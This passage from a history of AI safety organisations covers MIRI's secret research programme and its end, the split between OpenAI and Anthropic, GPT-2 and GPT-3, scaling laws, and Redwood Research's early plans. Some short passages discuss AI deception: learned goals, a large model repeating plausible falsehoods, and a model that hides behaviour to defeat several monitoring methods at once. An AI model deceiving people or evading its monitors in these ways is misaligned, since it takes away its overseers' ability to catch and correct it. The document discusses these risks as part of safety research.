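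The worry also made it harder to think. Soares and other researchers noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and machine learning researchers had no use for MIRI's earlier results anyway.

These arguments are in tension, because publishing ideas that nobody can use is not very dangerous. Soares answered that an idea's uses may become clear only after five or ten years. He accepted that this mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, which MIRI now thought more likely than before. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

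Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get advice from people elsewhere and show donors that its work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, since it was less short of money and many other people were doing outreach.

### Hiring engineers

MIRI's agent foundations work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician who closely shared its researchers' taste in problems. The new programme could also use good programmers, even those without a PhD, research experience or a background in machine learning. In its winter fundraiser, MIRI (2017) aimed to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. The first engineers included Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google for four years, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search startup.

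Hiring was slow at first. In late 2018 MIRI reported that the team had grown by two. A year later it had grown by eight, and another recruit due to join in February 2020 would bring it to 20. MIRI found most of its recruits through free four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk for computer scientists.

MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, though in 2017 it had expected to spend only $3.5 million that year. For 2020 it budgeted $6.4 million to $7.4 million, at least three times what it had spent in 2017.

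Even MIRI was moving from pure mathematics towards programming and experiments. Its engineers tested ideas in code, as the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did, but did not work mainly on neural networks.

### The end of the programme

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares was unsure whether the theory was flawed, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly (MIRI, 2020). Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. He thought alignment researchers had a deadline, so they should abandon work that was going too slowly and look for something that might be ready in time.

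MIRI did not stop for lack of money. It had received about $6.4 million that year, with $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, but it had aimed to start the year with enough cash to last at least 15 months. MIRI called its funding situation good and did not hold a winter fundraiser.

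Outsiders could learn little from the failure. Christiano had argued in 2016 that even a failed attempt at prosaic alignment should help show why the problem was hard. But Soares's announcement did not describe MIRI's designs or what had gone wrong with them, and he did not know the cause. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody else could build AI on different foundations.

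Some of the staff who had worked on the programme left MIRI. Others tried to rescue it or turned to different experiments.

MIRI had continued its agent foundations research throughout, but gave it less attention. MIRI graded its own public progress each year on a scale from 1 to 5. Its grade for research on how an agent can model a world that contains it fell from 5 in 2016 to 2 in 2017. Soares had predicted the drop, partly because of how MIRI was dividing its researchers' time.

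In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for an agent whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. An ordinary probabilistic reasoner can only shift its belief among the worlds on its list, so if the real one is missing, it may become confident in a false one.

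### Moves out of MIRI and into it

In August 2016 MIRI expected five people to work on its machine learning agenda: Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey. Taylor and LaVictoire had left by the following summer. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also listed four new full-time researchers. MIRI later wrote that those who had worked on the agenda moved on to other projects "on good terms".

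Critch took leave from MIRI to help start CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and he did not return to his old job. According to MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), he became CHAI's first research scientist and planned to keep working with MIRI and advising it. Critch doesn't explain on his website why he left, but he writes that he wants to work with students and faculty, and that he chose to study extreme risks from AI because many researchers are shy about discussing them. He gives a Berkeley course on safety and control for AGI in autumn 2018 as an example of his interests. A university suits these aims, but they may not have been his reason for moving. He also didn't abandon nonprofits, since he founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

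By then, DeepMind had recruited Leike and Krakovna, who both had ties to the older institutes. Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time at MIRI between technical work and recruiting, later went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on language models.

Other people moved from labs to MIRI. Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 after an internship with Christiano and others at OpenAI. He wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI would be the "easiest, most convenient place" to continue his research, and stressed that his beliefs about AI safety had not changed. He would keep working on Christiano's plan to supervise each generation of AI with help from the last. MIRI agreed that he could publish his work by default. Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at Google and on OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, also joined that year.

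Hubinger had recently written "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" with Garrabrant and three others. The paper discussed in machine learning terms a danger Yudkowsky had illustrated with evolution, that training might produce a system with its own goals. Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them prosaic. In January 2023 he explained why he was joining Anthropic.

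A researcher's employer does not always indicate what kind of research they do. Hubinger worked on prosaic alignment at MIRI, the organisation best known for doubting it. Ramana Kumar, a MIRI research associate, worked at DeepMind and wrote with Garrabrant in favour of approaches to alignment that do not require an AI to model people.

These moves were too few to be an exodus, and MIRI's research team was still growing at the end of 2019. Where newcomers started their careers affected the balance between nonprofits and labs more than these moves did.

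### Advice to newcomers

Many people who wanted to work on AI safety looked to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers that do good. Robert Wiblin, the host of its podcast, interviewed Amodei in 2017 and Christiano in 2018. 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* covered how important it is for the best safety team to be at the company with the best machine learning team. Christiano thought people could develop alignment methods elsewhere, but both guests worked at OpenAI and could describe from experience what a safety job there involved.

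In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published a guide to becoming a machine learning engineer who works on safety, written by Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. Olsson wrote that a good programmer could do this without a PhD, and recommended practising by reproducing the results of published papers. She also appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Daniel Ziegler, who had left a PhD programme at Stanford and prepared for about six weeks before getting a job at OpenAI.

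MIRI also wanted programmers, but most of those it hired worked on projects they could not discuss. Someone who learned to train neural networks could apply to several labs and university groups, and could publish results that would help them get their next job.

MIRI itself helped people take this path. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in November 2019, Shlegeris described a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. Some people who attended MIRI's workshops took jobs at other safety organisations. Soares had also recommended working at CHAI or on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

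The choice was confusing for newcomers. Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts would think their research direction was misguided. One reader complained that 80,000 Hours recommended nine "priority paths" that were among the most competitive careers in the world. An 80,000 Hours employee replied that the paths were broader than they looked and included people who were still building their skills. But he admitted that a concrete list of top options attracts people especially strongly, and that 80,000 Hours had not found a good way to deal with this.

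### What labs offered

The leading labs had far more computing power than a small nonprofit could afford. This mattered to anyone who wanted to experiment on large neural networks, though not much to MIRI's own programme. Labs also had experienced machine learning researchers who could teach newcomers. Hubinger, for example, interned with Christiano.

Pay is a less certain explanation. Soares wrote that many people wrongly assumed a nonprofit could not pay them enough, and that MIRI was generally willing to offer excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. However, the salary someone needs may be much lower than what a company will pay. Location and visas may also have mattered. MIRI required people on its new projects to work in Berkeley, so most foreigners would need an American visa, while DeepMind could hire in London.

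The main worry about labs was independence. Researchers who rely on a company for their salary and computing power may find it hard to oppose its plans, and the company may use their work to build better products. A commenter on the EA Forum, sean o h, later criticised 80,000 Hours for having long promoted safety and governance jobs at AI companies as a top career path. The commenter accepted that some of this work had mainly improved safety, but argued that much of it, such as learning from human feedback, had helped companies release products and advance capabilities. The commenter also thought policy staff had encouraged people to trust the companies too much.

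Nonprofits were not fully independent either. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of the money MIRI reported receiving in 2020, so MIRI could not easily have kept a team of that size without it. Secrecy also limited what MIRI's staff could contribute to public debate. In the comments on *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, one person objected that people who do private research can't tell others the true reasons for their beliefs. Company employees who must keep trade secrets have the same difficulty. Academics at CHAI or Stanford could explain their reasons more freely than staff at MIRI or OpenAI.

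### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI's leaders still doubted the labs' approach after their own had failed. In December 2020 they wrote that they were just as pessimistic as before about the popular alternatives, and that their next projects were unlikely to resemble them. This position was reasonable, since all the existing approaches could fail. But MIRI had now largely stopped offering programmers a way to work on alignment without working on neural networks.

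MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and discussing its views with other researchers. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he did not see a way out through hard work alone. After ChatGPT came out, the public and politicians took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023 MIRI shifted towards policy and communications. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected alignment researchers to find a solution in time. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and could do more good by providing technical support for regulation.

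By the end of 2024, MIRI was recruiting communications specialists and technical AI governance researchers (MIRI, 2024). It had closed its agent foundations team that summer. Abram Demski, one of the researchers who had joined in 2017, was by then applying for grants and jobs, according to his post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024).

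## The split at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2018–2021

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. He had joined as a safety researcher in 2016 and become vice president of research. About a dozen colleagues, including several who had led OpenAI's safety work, joined him at a new company, Anthropic. They had spent the previous three years arguing with OpenAI's other leaders about who should run the lab and what it owed its investors.

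### The charter's promise to a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

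The promise to help a rival gave OpenAI a lot of discretion, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to success. Still, few companies offer to help a competitor. Amodei himself had argued for the clause, according to notes that Tech Brew describes.

OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons.

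In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as evidence that the company's incentives were sound. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) pointed out that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for anyone.

### Capped profits and Microsoft's billion

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Donations had fallen far short of that. The new company could sell shares in its profits, but its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company.

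Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat on the board, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated this for The New Yorker in April 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes their findings in *OpenAI #16*. According to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against the plan, but OpenAI recorded an abstention after a lawyer warned that a dissenting vote might prompt an investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining and that the minutes record an abstention.

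Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead. It launched its first commercial product less than a year later.

During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the clause about assisting a rival, and Altman agreed to it. In June, with the deal about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

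That is probably too strong, since OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging with it. But Microsoft could now prevent a merger, and only three months earlier OpenAI had written that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing.

OpenAI eventually dropped the cap as well. In 2025 Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI project seemed likely, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic had chosen at its founding. The nonprofit still controls the company, but its 26% stake is now in ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

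### GPT-2 and the staged release

The language models that made OpenAI valuable began as a small project. In 2018 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, trained GPT-1, a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text. It attracted little attention outside the lab.

After the backflip experiment, Amodei's safety researchers wanted to try human feedback on something closer to real human concerns. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model good enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too limited for that. Radford gathered a larger and more varied collection of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models on it. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights.

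OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions over the following months while watching for misuse, and released the full model in November. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had a large part in the delay.

The staged release of GPT-2 was an early test of whether a lab could hold back a model for safety reasons. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but it had also published a description of its methods, which outsiders could follow to train their own version without waiting for the release.

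GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. Bill Gates was the last doubter among those at Microsoft considering an investment, and OpenAI's robots and game-playing agents had not impressed him. He wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which, according to Hao, swayed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Safety researchers had helped build GPT-2 for their own experiments, and Microsoft's investment then paid for much larger models.

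### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked part-time at OpenAI, published a paper on "scaling laws" with Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and others. They had found that a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of weights, and the model has enough text and training time, the error L is roughly

L = (c / N)^0.076

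where c is a constant. Doubling the number of weights therefore reduces the error by about 5%. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was about 117 times as large as GPT-2, so the formula predicts an error about 30% lower. A lab that knows this can estimate what a bigger computer will buy before paying for it.

Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips for training neural networks, and he proposed to use all of them at once. At the time, a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some thought growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. But Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, backed the plan, each for his own reasons. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020.

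Safety researchers pushed hardest for this, and they had two main arguments. The first was that the most important safety problems appear only in large models. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Dario Amodei gave the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion weights always gets the answer wrong, while one with 100 billion gets it right 70% to 80% of the time. The average error falls smoothly between the two sizes, but the ability to add appears suddenly. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, researchers who study only small models will not anticipate them.

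His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy at OpenAI, gave another example. A small model that cannot answer a question correctly gives a different muddled reply each time, while a larger one may repeat the same plausible falsehood and give arguments for it. She did not think the model intended to deceive anyone, but learning to catch such falsehoods requires a model that produces them.

This argument is sound, and later research on large models has supported it. But it shows only that safety researchers need access to capable models, not that they should be the first to build them.

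The other argument was about how soon to release models. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as it could but not release them immediately, so that it would be ahead of less careful competitors and could use its lead to make the models safe. This plan required OpenAI to keep its methods from spreading and its leaders to be willing to wait, but neither happened. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed publicly that larger models would be better, and "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, described how to train one. In June 2020 OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software use the model. Amodei had not wanted to release it so quickly, and he reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

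OpenAI's safety staff helped decide to build the models they studied. Dario Amodei writes on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. By then he was in charge of far more than safety, and he shared the work with people who were not safety researchers, such as Radford and Sutskever. But Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3, had helped write the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Daniela Amodei led the language project with Radford.

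### Quarrels among OpenAI's leaders

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin described the personal side of the split in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Both companies were preparing to go public, so people on each side had a reason to make the other look bad.

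The first serious quarrel was about selling AGI to governments. In autumn 2017 Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually the American government, to coordinate. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China. He thought selling to all of them would preserve the balance of power. Amodei saw this as close to treason and considered resigning.

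Accounts differ on how serious the idea was. Hagey and Jin reported that it circulated only briefly, and Brockman says he did not mean it seriously. But Farrow and Marantz found documents from the time that show executives growing more excited about what they called the "countries plan", and at least one possible donor heard about it. The documents make it hard to believe that the plan was only a joke. Clark told Farrow and Marantz that the aim was to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country would have to pay because it would be dangerous not to. OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

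A second quarrel was about who was in charge. In 2017 Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not run the lab. He later learned that Altman had told those two they could remove Altman as chief executive. All three men have confirmed an understanding of this kind, though Brockman called it informal.

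Then Brockman wanted to work on language models. Dario Amodei, the research director, refused to have him on the project. Altman pressed for a compromise, and Daniela Amodei offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting Dario listed his reasons, including that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, who felt his bosses were using him in their own fight. Brockman stayed off the project. Nothing in this episode suggests that the two sides disagreed about safety, though whoever controlled the language project would have a lot of influence over how OpenAI used the models.

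Amodei also wanted more credit. In 2018 he was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. He was later angry that Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter than Amodei, discussed it on a podcast. When Altman promoted Amodei in November 2019, Altman promised the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

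This truce lasted a few months. Altman then accused Dario and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman denied having said it. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the leaders to review one another's work. Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

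In late 2020 Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board, and he would not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a long memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. "Market" companies, in which he included OpenAI, try to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. "Public good" companies do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

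### Three explanations of the split

OpenAI announced the departures in friendly terms on 29 December 2020. It wrote that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research (OpenAI, 2020). Altman said he looked forward to working with them. Mira Murati, who took charge of research, products and partnerships, argued that putting models into products gave OpenAI experience in deploying them safely, so OpenAI did not accept that selling products came at the expense of safety.

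In *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, Waters and Kruppa (May 2021) gave a less friendly explanation for the split. Two people familiar with it told them that it followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.

Anthropic's founders at first avoided criticising OpenAI. In the 2022 podcast interview, Dario Amodei said they had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety inside a larger organisation, and had decided they wanted an organisation that did nothing else. He gave a similar account in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), saying that he and his colleagues trusted one another and believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that larger models would keep getting better, and that size alone would not give a model good values. He was blunter by June 2026, when he cited distrust and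 dishonesty at OpenAI in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

His account became harsher as the two companies became fiercer rivals, which is a reason for caution. But his complaint dates from his time at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that he was one of the staff members who compiled memos about Altman there. He wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

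Brockman traces a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic to a 2016 argument at the house where the Amodeis and Karnofsky lived. He thought the people building AI should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario Amodei and Karnofsky preferred to tell the government first. In his view, OpenAI stood for openness and Anthropic's founders stood for control by a careful few.

These explanations can all be true. The founders wanted more safety research, they did not trust Altman to keep his promises about it, and they wanted more power over the lab's most important project. The dispute over Microsoft's veto shows how closely these motives were connected, since Altman's promises about safety would help only if he kept them. But a dispute about safety alone would not explain why Brockman could not work on language models.

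### Who left and who stayed

Most of those who left did so between December 2020 and February 2021. The table covers the people who had led safety, policy or language model research, and some who stayed.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic |
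| Chris Olah | Led research on interpretability | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Led the work on scaling laws | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led an alignment team | Founded a new nonprofit |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led safety research | DeepMind, in 2019 |
| Alec Radford | Started the GPT models | Stayed |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Stayed |
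| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning | Stayed |
| Joshua Achiam | Safety research | Stayed |

Reports of the total vary because some count only founders and others include early employees. Daniela Amodei spoke of an original team of seven. AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least eleven people, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* put the number at around twelve besides the Amodeis. The eleven include Catherine Olsson, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide and had already moved from OpenAI to Google Brain by 2018. Not everyone who left OpenAI that winter joined Anthropic. Jacob Jackson, for example, started his own project.

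Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors went to Anthropic: Brown, Kaplan, Clark, Dario Amodei, McCandlish, Benjamin Mann, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the team moved there. The eight included the first two authors, who usually do the most work, and the last, who usually supervises it, though OpenAI kept Radford and its supercomputer.

The loss to safety research was greater, at least among its leaders. Within about two months OpenAI lost the heads of its work on safety and policy, on interpretability, and on alignment. Four of the researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were at OpenAI in 2020. The three who had worked mainly on safety or interpretability left, while the fourth, Schulman, stayed until 2024. Less senior safety researchers, such as Achiam and Jacob Hilton, also stayed.

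In a LessWrong discussion titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one reader concluded that OpenAI was now more likely to increase the risk from AI, depending on what Christiano did. Another reader reported that Christiano had left too, and the first wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI.

Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in January 2021 to lead its alignment team. He had worked with Christiano and Amodei on the 2017 human preferences paper. OpenAI thus replaced its departing alignment leaders with one of their closest collaborators and kept developing the method they had invented with him. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated that 90% of the people discussed there ended up working for Anthropic.

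### The case for a new lab

Anthropic launched publicly on 28 May 2021 with $124 million from investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind, led the round. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part. According to Anthropic (2021), the money was for "computationally-intensive research" on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. The sum was about 17 times what MIRI had expected to spend in 2020 and four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The next year Anthropic raised another $580 million for what it called "large-scale experimental infrastructure".

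The founders wanted to do safety research on models close to the state of the art. Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, which a lab needs whatever its goals. In his view, the important thing was how researchers used them. Anthropic's staff trained large models and studied each in several ways. Some looked inside the models, some trained them with human feedback, and others measured how they might affect society.

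He also had a mathematical reason for using several methods. If one method catches 90% of the bad things a model does, 10% get through. A second method that also catches 90% adds almost nothing if it catches the same ones. But if the two methods fail independently, only 10% of the remaining 10%, or 1% of the total, get past both. The methods might not fail independently, however, because a model that was trying to hide something might defeat both for the same reason. This was the kind of failure that most worried Yudkowsky.

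Amodei thought some of this work could be done outside companies. Training the largest models had become too expensive for universities, but he thought academics could develop new methods and do some interpretability research without those models. The Anthropic team would publish its safety research so that others could use it.

The founders' second reason was legal. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Daniela Amodei gave the example of a language model that Anthropic thought was unsafe. An ordinary company's shareholders might sue if it refused to sell such a model, but Anthropic's shareholders could not win that suit if the company's public purpose conflicted with their profits.

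This legal form protects managers who want to put safety first but does not require them to. Under Delaware law, such a company has to tell its stockholders every two years that it is working for the public benefit, and nobody audits the claim, as AI Business noted. Dario Amodei thought the form mattered mostly as a way to tell investors and employees what to expect.

Their third reason was that a careful company could influence others by its example. Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should not race ahead, build models much bigger than other labs' or create excitement about giant models. He said it should stay reasonably close to the state of the art and encourage other labs to adopt good practices. He expected the best AI laws to require such practices, because legislators often get rules wrong when they write them for a technology that does not yet exist. This strategy works only if other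 companies take notice of Anthropic, so it cannot fall far behind them.

### The charge that the founders sped up a race

Safety researchers mostly welcomed the new company, but some later decided that it had made things worse. Remmelt Ellen, who had helped run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, made one of the most detailed cases for this view in 2025. Ellen called the founders "moderate accelerationists" and admitted that the critique was not a balanced analysis.

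Most of Ellen's evidence concerns what Amodei's circle did before leaving OpenAI. By Ellen's figures, in three years they came to use 100 times as much data, 1,000 times as many weights and 10,000 times as much computing power. They also published the scaling laws, which showed competitors where to invest. Because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Facebook asked their managers for more. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and thought Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

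Ellen argued that starting Anthropic repeated an old mistake. People worried about AI had supported DeepMind, then OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and then Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each time, the new lab came to depend on a large technology company for money and computers, and the race gained another competitor.

The founders had expected other companies to build such models soon anyway. The evidence for this is mixed. Google had invented the network design that the GPT models used, and it had the money, chips and researchers to build them. But Hao found that Google's leaders and investors in China did not commit fully to language models until after ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI made the race start sooner, though nobody can tell by how much.

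Christiano has offered a different defence. If AI developers had moved slowly while computer chips kept improving, a company could later have bought a huge number of cheap chips and made a sudden leap, giving everyone else little time to adapt. Christiano thinks this danger was real, and that avoiding it was worth more than all the additional safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen objected that the supply of chips grows with demand. When OpenAI used more of them, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips. Anyone who wants to race can also use Christiano's argument to justify it.

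The charge is weaker against Anthropic's first two years. Its researchers trained the first version of Claude, the company's chatbot, in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic could probably have started a commercial race before OpenAI did if it had wanted to. The company also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. However, ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3, so Anthropic's founders had helped make it possible.

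Anthropic competed openly after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 reporters obtained an investor presentation in which it said it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement a year earlier that Anthropic should not race ahead. His defenders could reply that staying "reasonably close to the state of the art" became far more expensive once its competitors were spending billions.

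Amodei has been open about the risk he is taking. In 2023 he guessed that things would go really well but gave a 10% or 20% chance that they would not. Joining the race makes sense to someone who accepts these odds and believes other companies would build the same systems less carefully. MIRI's leaders thought disaster was likely, and people who agree with them, or who think the other companies would have been much slower, will think the founders should have used their influence to stop the race.

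The hope that Anthropic would lead by example depended on it holding back even when rivals did not. In 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause if it could not make a new model safe enough. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Anthropic revised the policy in early 2026 and will no longer hold back a model on its own for this reason. At about the same time, OpenAI dropped its promise to help a careful rival.

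## Nonprofits that took up experiments on language models, 2021

Anthropic's founders raised $124 million partly to train large models and study their safety. Smaller groups could not afford to train such models, but by 2021 they could experiment on ones that others had trained. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since June 2020. In March 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, a much smaller imitation of GPT-3 that anyone could download and retrain.

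Language models also suited safety experiments better than the older models. An agent in DeepMind's gridworlds could only move around a board, so "harm" had to mean something like pushing a box into a corner. A language model can write about people getting hurt in more ways than any simple program can recognise, so researchers could test whether a model would learn a rule that people understand but can't write in code.

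Funders and recruits wanted this kind of work too. Open Philanthropy asked for deep learning proposals that autumn. Redwood Research, a new nonprofit in Berkeley, guessed that 30 to 100 people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed.

### Redwood's founders and their reasons

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, had a PhD in physics and had published some machine learning papers while earning it. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had spent three years as a software engineer and two at MIRI. Bill Zito ran operations and wrote software. By October 2021 Redwood had a staff of ten, including Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on GPT-3 and several alignment projects at OpenAI. The board consisted of Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky.

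That month Redwood's leaders answered questions on the EA Forum. Redwood planned to take ideas from alignment theorists, such as Christiano, and find out how to make them work in practice. Its leaders thought an organisation would produce more good alignment research if it worked on nothing else. They also wanted to do work that no one else would have done, such as trying out complicated training schemes that a company might not bother with.

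Redwood did not intend to build advanced AI, so its methods would matter only if the leading labs used them. Its leaders had a simple model in which a lab adopts a safety method if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. That pressure could come from managers, employees, investors, regulators or customers. As a deliberately silly example of inconvenience, they imagined a safe system that had to be written in Haskell, when the usual machine learning software is in Python. Even if the method was good, a lab would be very reluctant to rewrite everything.

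Redwood hoped to reduce the inconvenience by working out the practical problems on smaller models first. One of its leaders guessed that about 30% of the risk of an AI accident came from cases where researchers more or less solved alignment in time but labs did not use the solution.

They also answered the argument that safety researchers need the very best models. They guessed, without confidence, that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with existing AI, and that ten or more undone projects might be as useful as the 2017 experiments on human preferences. They conceded that an independent group might do worse research if it lost touch with top machine learning researchers or needed technology that only a lab could develop. They expected work at the labs to vary less in value but to be less likely to be extremely useful.

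When someone asked them to imagine that Redwood had failed by 2027, they named bad management and overly difficult projects as possible causes. They also saw a big risk that the projects would succeed but be useless because Redwood had misunderstood the alignment problem.

### Money and recruits

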